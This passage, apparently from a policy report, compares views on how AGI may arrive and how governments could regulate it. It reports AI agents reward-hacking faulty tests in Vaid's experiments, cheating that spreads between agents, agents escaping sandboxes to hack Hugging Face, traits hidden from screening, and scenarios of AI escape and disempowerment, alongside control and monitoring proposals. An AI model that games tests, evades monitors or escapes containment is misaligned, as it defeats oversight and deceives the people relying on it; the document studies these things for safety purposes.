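Researchers at Google DeepMind partly accept this criticism. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present approach is insufficient for human-level AGI. One limitation is that a model no longer changes once people are using it. But they think many of the missing pieces could be extensions of what already exists.

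Genewein and colleagues call a change an "evolution" of the present approach if a large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. Examples are continual learning, in which a model would keep learning from its work without losing what it learned before, and longer memory. In a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the main computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text takes about four times the computation. Some newer designs would only double it, and developers can also let a model look things up in a large external store. Genewein and colleagues expect that AGI will need some of these evolutions.

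A paradigm shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or way of training. They think it would most likely come after evolutions of the present approach reach their limits, and that it could greatly reduce the data or energy needed. But they consider it "near impossible" to predict.

It is hard to predict when a new paradigm will arrive. Researchers can measure how much text models handle each year and extend the trend, but a paradigm has no trend before it exists. Anyone who could describe it well enough to predict its arrival would be close to inventing it. Even people working on the right idea can misjudge it. LeCun spent years advocating systems that learn by predicting parts of their input, but he expected the big success to come from video and was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

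World models blur the distinction between a paradigm shift and an evolution of current methods. Genewein and colleagues mention explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift, but they also list robust internal world models among the evolutions, whether developers build them in or they emerge during training. If a future language model learned a good world model from video and simulations, LeCun would have been right that language models lacked one but wrong that they were a dead end. Past experience somewhat favours evolution, since most gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

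### Similar doubts, different policies

LeCun has long opposed regulating AI research. In 2021 he said he preferred "regulating a particular application rather than a technology" (The Star, *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*, 2021). One such application is automatic emergency braking in cars, which uses the kind of neural network LeCun developed. Europe has made it mandatory, which he credits with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions.

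While at Meta, he also warned that rules on research and development could lead to regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The Decoder reported this in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. In his UN speech, he compared limiting access to AI on security grounds to restricting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". He worries that a handful of American and Chinese companies could come to control most of the information people receive. He helped start Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would train an open model together by exchanging its parameters without sharing their data.

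LeCun told Knees and Holtermann that he doesn't see language models as dangerous because he doesn't consider them intelligent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

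But a system can be dangerous because it is not intelligent enough. LeCun came close to this point in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), where he said that today's systems cannot predict the outcome of their actions and that acting without that ability "might be dangerous". He sees this as a reason to build a better kind of AI, but someone else could reasonably see it as a reason to regulate the kind that companies are selling now.

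Gary Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he repeated this in September 2026. Later that month, on the day technology executives met President Trump, he argued that self-regulation was "not enough", in an interview titled *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (PBS News, 2026). In October he warned that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he supports holding companies liable for damage but says that "liability is pointless" without the right regulation. His case for regulation does not require AGI to be near, because an unreliable system can do harm as soon as people depend on it.

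However, Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar because "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad". He thinks the bill would leave the United States behind and pays too little attention to present harms. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but prefers a rule that would let companies build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them.

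Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose different policies, because they weigh risks and benefits differently or have different options. Settling the technical question would not end the disagreement between LeCun and Marcus. Both distrust the leading AI companies, but LeCun expects regulation to entrench them, while Marcus expects them to do harm without it.

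### Whether the need for new methods gives governments time

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and has often debated him, argues that even if AGI needs a new method, governments cannot wait until someone finds one. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he responds to people who think AGI is possible but many decades away. He argues that nobody can be sure that "some trick on top of current methods" won't be enough and, more importantly, that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to put in place.

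Bengio suggested that the missing step toward AGI might be to combine the knowledge of GPT-4, then a leading language model, with the planning ability of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Developers have since moved in that direction by using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length. This fairly modest addition greatly improved the models' mathematics and coding. LeCun and his opponents still dispute whether a few more such additions would be enough to reach AGI.

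The second point holds even if LeCun is right about the methods. Waiting for a breakthrough before starting to regulate is safe only if:

time from visible breakthrough to AGI > time to pass and enforce a law

Whether governments can safely wait for the missing method before regulating depends on how long AGI takes to follow it, not on how far away AGI is. Suppose AGI is 15 years away, the method appears in year 12, and a treaty takes five years. Governments that wait for the method would finish the treaty two years after AGI arrives. To finish in time, they would have to start by year 10, when nobody could yet tell them what the method would be.

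The length of the first interval is uncertain. LeCun says an idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did. But adoption can be quick once a method clearly works. He recalls that practically every mobile speech system used deep learning within eighteen months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition. The transformer took longer, about five years from the first paper in 2017 to ChatGPT. Companies now have far more compute to test a promising idea at full scale, which could shorten the wait next time.

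LeCun expects plenty of warning before AGI arrives. He thinks it needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and he told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear, according to Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. He also rejects the idea that a small team could build AGI in secret, because hard scientific problems need the whole research community. If he is right, governments will see earlier breakthroughs before the final one. But they might not recognise the final one in advance, and AGI could follow it quickly because the other parts would already exist.

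### A breakthrough that needs little compute

A new method might also need little computing power. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Evolution shaped the human brain for this, so a computer starting from scratch might not be able to learn as efficiently, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that today's training runs are close to as efficient as they could be.

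A way to build AGI with little computing power would weaken any policy that relies on controlling chips. After the AI Futures Project published Plan A, one critic objected that the plan restricts the use of giant computing clusters but leaves people free to share ideas, and even requires companies to publish their research. Someone might then discover and publish an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes has a similar worry. He thinks that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, and that tens of thousands of groups could probably train a superintelligence once the new paradigm was known.

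Even a less dramatic breakthrough could upset Plan A. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a method that needed only a thousandth of the compute would deliver more than six years of progress at once. The planners also expect inspectors to miss about 1.5% of the world's chips. A method 67 times more efficient could let those hidden chips do as much as all the world's chips can do with today's methods.

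One reply is that about 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on scale, meaning that the improvements save a much larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. A hypothetical new method might halve the compute needed to train a small model but cut the compute for a frontier model by 99%. A small laboratory would gain little from it, so controls on large clusters would still limit most progress.

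Plan A would also try to slow work on algorithms directly. Regulators would steer companies towards improvements that come from using more compute, and companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms if they had to share them. The critic doubted that sharing would have this effect, because researchers made many of the field's advances with no prospect of keeping them secret. Google, for example, published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

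The 90% figure is a rough estimate based on past improvements. It suggests that a breakthrough needing little computing power is unlikely in any given year if progress continues as before. But LeCun and Marcus think progress will require a different kind of method. A government that agrees with them therefore has less reason to rely on chip controls alone, even if it believes AGI is far away.

The critic would go further than Plan A and penalise researchers for sharing new ideas, which is close to MIRI's proposed ban on research. This might well slow progress, since LeCun says that secrecy slows research, but it is the kind of restriction he most opposes. Marcus prefers a less drastic rule based on how capable and autonomous a system is, not on how much compute went into it, so more efficient methods would not make the rule obsolete. But regulators could enforce it only on systems they knew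 about, and the cheaper AGI became to build, the easier it would be to hide.

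## The view that AGI will emerge from many interacting systems

Some researchers think general ability could appear first in a network of AI systems that pass work to one another, while each system is still too limited to count as AGI by itself. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner even though none of its employees could build one alone. In the two views above, by contrast, somebody builds a single system that counts as AGI.

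If AGI arrived this way, nobody would have trained it, and people might argue for years about whether it had arrived at all.

### From AI services to "patchwork AGI"

Drexler (2019) set out an early version of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. AI products provide services, such as translation and image recognition. Creating a new service involves tasks such as finding out what the client wants and building, testing and upgrading a system. If AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too. The collection of services could then produce almost any new service on request, although no single part could do everything. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides, he wrote that "comprehensive" plays the same role in this term as "general"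 does in AGI.

This model includes recursive self-improvement, but the loop runs through many separate tools, so no machine has to rewrite itself. Drexler thought this would also be safer. A translation system might contain a lot of knowledge about chemistry and history, but its job ends when it produces the text, so it doesn't need long-term plans. He saw little reason to build an all-purpose agent if services could already do everything it would do. But he warned that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that researchers needed to study when a collection of services might start to behave like one.

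Language models have since turned out to be much broader than those services. One model can translate a contract and write a program, which is evidence against a future of narrow systems. But companies now sell AI agents, which use a model to take actions such as searching the web or running code, and have begun to connect them to one another.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that such connections could produce a "patchwork AGI". The argument is mainly economic. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the best model costs $10 a step, and specialised agents can do 95 of the steps for $1 each. The whole job would cost $1,000 with the best model alone, but $145 if the agents did those 95 steps. If each handover between agents cost more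 than about $8.50, though, the best model alone would be cheaper.

Shared technical standards therefore matter a great deal to this route. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to data and tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate. If such standards make it very easy for agents to hand tasks to each other, Tomašev and colleagues think the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. If connecting agents stays difficult, the network will stay sparse and any AGI that depends on it will come later.

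### A task divided among four agents

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of agents producing a financial report. Agent A can plan and write but has no other tools. It asks agent B, which can search, to find a company's filings and recent news. Agent C, which specialises in reading long documents, extracts the figures. Agent D can run code, so it analyses the trend.

Suppose C finds that revenue rose from $80 million to $100 million to $120 million. D calculates that growth fell from 25% to 20%. B finds a news story about a lost customer. A combines these findings and writes that growth is slowing, possibly because of the lost customer. None of the four could have produced this report alone.

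The financial report illustrates the mechanism, but to count as AGI, the network would have to do such work routinely across most kinds of cognitive tasks. One model with a search tool and a code interpreter can now produce the whole report, so the four agents needed each other only because each lacked some tools. Genewein and colleagues concede that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial. Developers give copies of one general model different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. If that continues, the model itself might reach AGI first, and the network would just run many copies of it. The patchwork view is more convincing where agents differ in ways a developer can't easily copy, such as access to private data.

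Groups of systems can also compound mistakes. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and nobody checks the work, a chain of four steps succeeds 81% of the time and a chain of forty only 13%.

### Groups that act as single agents

A group may also have aims or beliefs that its members lack. Philosophers of group agency, notably Christian List and Philip Pettit, study cases like the following. Three agents decide whether to approve a loan, which requires both enough income and enough collateral:

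| | Enough income? | Enough collateral? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on each of the two conditions and bases its decision on the results, it approves the loan, although two of its three members would refuse it. An inspector who interviewed each agent separately could easily predict the wrong decision.

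Drawing on 2026 work by Tomašev and others, Genewein and colleagues apply the idea to what might follow AGI. They imagine fully automated corporations that outperform any individual AGI, as a research institute outperforms any one scientist. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Unlike patchwork AGI, which is a route to AGI, this route starts from AGI and leads to superintelligence. It seems easier to defend, because the members would already be generally capable, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical models would gain from working together.

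Patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. The network could gain skills gradually, or its ability could jump when someone releases better software for dividing up tasks, even if no underlying model has changed. People might still do some of the work. Tomašev and colleagues would count a network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it hired people for narrow jobs but set the goals and coordinated the work itself.

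### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies Darwin's theory of evolution to AI literally. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI agents differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers and rival firms copy the successful ones.

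A simple model shows how quickly a trait could spread:

ratio after n generations = starting ratio × (1 + s)^n

The ratio is the number of agents with the trait divided by the number without it, and s is the trait's copying advantage. If 1% of agents have a trait that gets them copied 10% more often, about half will have it after 48 generations, which would take four years if companies replaced their agents every month.

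Hendrycks worries about traits that help an agent succeed at people's expense. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it may earn more, and other firms may copy it. An agent built into all of a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it lasts longer. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, which is misleading because he applies the word even to an AI that takes over someone's job with no intention of harming anyone.

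One objection is that people do the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and AI companies can retrain or withdraw agents they dislike. In the simple model, if developers remove a share d of the agents with the trait in each generation, the ratio changes by a factor of (1 + s) × (1 − d). With a 10% copying advantage, developers need to remove a little over 9% to make the trait decline. If they remove only 5%, the trait still spreads, a bit less than half as fast as it would without removals.

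Hendrycks replies that breeders of AI compete with each other. A firm that screens its agents strictly may lose business to one that doesn't. Screening also misses traits that agents hide, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests with software that changed how the engine ran during them. An agent also becomes harder to remove once a business depends on it. Hendrycks would even say that choosing an AI because it is competitive is natural selection, no matter who chooses it.

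With that last step, the argument succeeds partly by definition. The important question is which traits competition rewards, and the answer depends on customers and laws. A bank might pay more for an agent that reliably obeys the law. Drexler disagrees with Hendrycks on this point, arguing that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because human guidance is part of what makes a product useful.

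One of Hendrycks's examples also shows that people can change the outcome. American regulators must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years. He accepts that the three conditions don't determine how strong the selection will be. His argument is therefore a good reason to make harmful traits unprofitable, but it doesn't show that those traits will prevail.

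### Gradual disempowerment

A network of AI systems could cause harm without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their societies step by step, even if every AI did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments need people, which is part of why they serve them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If companies replace workers with AI, people earn a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages also depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their populations. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a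 crowd, but a government could replace them with machines that would obey.

People might notice this and try to stop it, but the obvious remedies have side effects. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the government just as it needed them less. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying against limits. A company or country that held out could fall behind its rivals. In the milder version, people stay rich but decide less and less. In the worst version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

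This argument applies whether or not AGI comes from a network, because the incentives would be much the same if one company supplied all the AI. It requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people in nearly every role, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope, since Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they exist beforehand, although Norway still needed its citizens to work and to staff the state.

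### Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads

All these arguments assume that a group of agents can behave differently from its members. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

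Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong. For example, the test might expect 7 for an input whose correct answer was 6, so correct code failed. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returned 7 for that input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

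Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The main comparisons below all use one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What Vaid changed or compared | Cheated | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat was visible | 94% | 4% with only honest work visible |
| A note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the note |
| Agents moved to a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% who had seen no earlier work |
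| A fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |
| In networks of 256, at least one neighbour had cheated | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |
| In the same networks, honest agents posted warnings | 12% after three rounds | 30% without warnings |

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Many agents cheated without seeing anyone else's work when they were told, in one sentence, that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a cleaner test, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, an older model.

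An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated, perhaps because the cheat showed them code that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After acceptance, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

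This is strong evidence that tests of agents in isolation can miss how they will behave together. It has little bearing on whether general ability can emerge from a group, because the agents learned a shortcut from one another and solved nothing harder than one agent could. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

The experiments only partly support Hendrycks. Agents copied what the system rewarded, even though the instructions forbade it. But natural selection also requires the trait to last, and when the networks of 256 moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating might last longer if agents shared a permanent memory or if developers trained new models on the accepted work, but Vaid did not test this.

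Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents through a message board. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged cheating more than it caused it.

### What governments could regulate instead

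Rules for single models could miss patchwork AGI because checking that each agent is safe does not ensure that the system is safe, a gap that *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes. Gradual disempowerment leaves regulators with even less to inspect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

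Tomašev and colleagues propose governing networks of agents with rules that resemble financial regulation more than product testing. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable digital identity linked to a legal owner. If a group of agents caused harm, courts could hold the whole group liable, much as they hold a company liable even when no single employee is to blame. Owners would need insurance, and insurers would charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them.

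Agents would also have to put down a deposit before taking on important work. If an owner could gain $10,000 from cheating and the chance of detection was 20%, the deposit would need to exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance of detection rose to 50%, that threshold would fall to $20,000. Deposits thus depend on good monitoring, and overseers would have to watch the whole network for clusters of agents that were quickly becoming more capable. They would keep some warning thresholds secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, could slow or stop trading between agents.

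Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning. That is plausible if agents have to trade through a supervised market. The plan would separate this market from the open internet and the financial system, and people would approve important actions. But agents are valuable because they can act in the real world, which this separation would limit, and people could not review millions of actions a day. Whoever ran the plan's central registry would also have great power, and a company or the AI itself might take control of the registry. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that many of their measures still need development.

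Governments may have more control than this view implies. If most agents run on a few companies' models, regulators can still require those companies to test their models in groups. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during such tests, and accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. These are fairly cheap changes that a regulator could ask for now. A universal identity system is harder to add once millions of agents are already trading without one. Hendrycks points to the internet, which its designers built for academics without much thought for security and which engineers have been patching for decades.

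## The view that AI will change society slowly, like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should worry less about how general ability might arise and more about what happens when people try to use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of, and because they think the history of other technologies is a good guide to how it will spread. Normal technologies can still be important, and they include electricity and the internet.

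Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable. They describe what they consider the median outcome and don't try to look beyond it. They point out that someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers.

### Why each stage takes time

A new AI method affects society only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations change how they work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, used software as an example:

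| Stage | Example in software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models get better at writing code | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is limited |
| Products | Companies build coding agents around the models | The products have to work reliably in real conditions |
| Early use | Programmers learn which jobs to give the agents | People need time to change their habits |
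| Adaptation | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | Organisations, training and laws have to change |

The first stage matters least to the argument, which is meant to hold however fast methods improve.

The second stage is slow wherever mistakes are harmful. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took over two decades because companies could not safely put thousands of cars on the road while they still drove badly. Tests can also mislead developers. A sepsis-prediction tool made by the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on doctors having already spotted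 the infection.

Average scores can also hide unreliability. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks. If it always completes the same 70 out of 100, a business can hand those 70 to it. But if it has a 30% chance of failing at each task, it will get the same task right five times in a row only 17% of the time. Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks the Princeton team examined distinguished between these cases. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

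The last stage is the slowest, and electricity is the main example. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric power source but kept the gears and belts that carried power through the building. They gained little until they realised that they could send power wherever they wanted it and arrange the whole factory around a production line. This required new buildings and new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. According to the economic historian Paul David, the benefits hardly appeared in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station.

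Software engineers may be meeting a similar limit. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. At that share, a 30-week project would still take 21 weeks if AI made the coding ten times as fast. *AI 2027* also assumes that superhuman coders would speed up the overall work less than the coding itself, but it expects AI to take over deciding what to build soon afterwards.

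A company can release a new AI model to everyone at once, which was not possible with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this probably makes adoption slightly faster. They think it mostly makes adoption feel faster, because people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear about it.

### Intelligence and power

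Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. By their ancestors' standards, they are already superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool that makes people more capable as it improves, so they think the useful comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

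Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where AI wins alone and a human partner can hardly improve on its moves, because few depend on long, fast calculation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think the remaining errors in many fields come from chance, so more intelligence would not remove them.

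*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, granted that intelligence is hard to define in close cases, such as whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. But it argued that Mozart was clearly smarter than a tree shrew, and that AI could one day be that far ahead of people. Scott Alexander added that humans did not evolve to be as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were talking about trained teams with tools, so the limits of the human brain were irrelevant.

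This answer is only partly convincing, because chess players have tools too. A person using AI does better than the AI alone only while the person still contributes something. It is still unclear how many tasks will end up like chess, but the two predictions are useful because researchers can test them.

### Control without relying on alignment

To escape human control, AI would have to gain a great deal of power and then use it against people's wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could stop a superintelligence from gaining power, so the outcome depends entirely on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on keeping AI from gaining that power.

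A company that uses an AI agent to pay its invoices could rely on the agent's training to keep it honest, or have an employee approve every payment, which would save little time and might soon become a formality. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods between these extremes, many of which engineers already use. The company could give the agent access only to the invoices and an account with a low limit. Other software could halt all payments if the number of payments suddenly jumped, and could delay each payment for a day so that staff could cancel it. Auditors could test the agent with fake invoices. These measures would offer some protection even if the agent's training had failed.

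Alignment is also a weak defence against criminals, because a model often has no information about how its output will be used. The same persuasive email could be used for advertising or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, which protect people whether or not AI wrote the email.

AI that behaves well in tests and badly later is harder to deal with. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem, and expect companies to give AI consequential work only after it has done less important work well. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. The AI Futures Project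 objects to giving such risks a lower priority. The asteroid example arguably supports that objection, because it would have been unwise to dismiss the 2% before the measurements, and nobody yet has an equally decisive measurement for AI.

Controls also have to work in practice. If LeCun is right that leaky sandboxes let OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, ordinary engineering could have prevented the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, had not done it well enough.

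Supporters of this view expect market forces to encourage safety, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. The self-driving company Cruise, for example, took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Supporters accept that markets don't always work this way, so they want safety regulation to fill the gaps. Harm is much harder to trace to a social media feed than to a car, for instance, and regulators have been slow to act on social media.

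### Resilience and better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a strategy based mainly on resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. A government can build resilience before it knows exactly what will go wrong, by requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts and helping organisations defend their computers. These measures would be useful however AI develops.

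Some of their other proposals are riskier. Encouraging open models, which anyone can download, would reduce the power of the largest companies and give defenders better tools. Dividing oversight among several regulators would avoid dependence on one. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because developers can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

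The two also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They reject policies based on guessed probabilities of catastrophe, and they don't expect experts to agree about the risks. But governments can pay to gather missing evidence. Researchers know little about how criminals use AI, for example, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't report. Governments could require more disclosure from companies and fund joint studies by researchers who disagree.

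They would even judge other AI policies partly by the evidence those policies produce. This standard doesn't always favour openness, because although outside researchers can study an open model more thoroughly, a company can more easily monitor how people use a closed one.

### The case against restricting who may build AI

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build it or banning open models. They call such policies nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the nuclear rules could be enforced, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They say AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are widely known, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best.

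Plan A's supporters would answer that advanced chips are the equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan share the worry that a much cheaper way to train models could make such controls ineffective, and add that the damage would be greater if a country had neglected its other defences.

They also worry about single points of failure. If most hospitals and banks depended on the same model, anyone who found a flaw in it could attack them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Safety research would suffer too, because only researchers at the few permitted companies could study the best models closely.

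If AI is a normal technology, the main dangers come from people and organisations that use it to do harm, for example by exploiting workers or undermining democracy. Concentrating control of AI in a few companies and governments to guard against superintelligence would make those dangers worse. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, making AI widely available could release a superintelligence that nobody could control. They don't think a compromise between the two approaches can avoid both dangers.

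These mistakes may not be equally easy to correct. A government can repeal a licensing law, even if officials are reluctant to give up the power, but it could not recall an uncontrolled superintelligence. The case against restrictions therefore depends heavily on its proponents' view that superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent or impossible.

### Slow adoption and fast attacks

A reader can accept the theory's claims about the economy but reject its claims about safety, as the journalist Derek Thompson roughly did in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that the effects on jobs so far looked normal, but argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He thought this could justify extraordinary regulation that stops companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

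In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers do not have to wait for slow adoption. A hospital might need ten years to reorganise around AI, while a criminal could use a new model on the day of its release. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Programs that find security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited most, partly because they had better access to their own systems. But the early internet gave attackers a large advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real danger during the transition to more capable AI.

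People who hold this view are open to some attempts to gain time. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare. They are more suspicious of rules that restrict people before there is evidence of harm, burden companies for what criminals do, or bypass the normal lawmaking process.

Their biggest practical problem is that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, and they admit that the US government is bad at this. If it doesn't improve, they expect it to resort to harsher and less effective measures. A government that can't organise good defences might reasonably want to delay dangerous models by even a few months, although it would gain little unless it used the time.

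### AI that could remove its own obstacles

The main reason to doubt that AI will follow the historical pattern is that AI as capable as the best engineers and managers could redesign a factory, which electricity could not do.

The AI Futures Project also thinks the most eager users will determine how fast AI changes society, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious ones. Doctors can ask a chatbot about a patient without waiting for their hospital to approve an AI system, though the two sides cite surveys that differ widely on how many do something like this (76% and about 12%). The AI Futures Project's argument requires only three groups to adopt AI quickly: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models. If they built a superintelligence, it could help them overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading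 officials to cut red tape. *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves out military AI, so it barely covers the armed forces.

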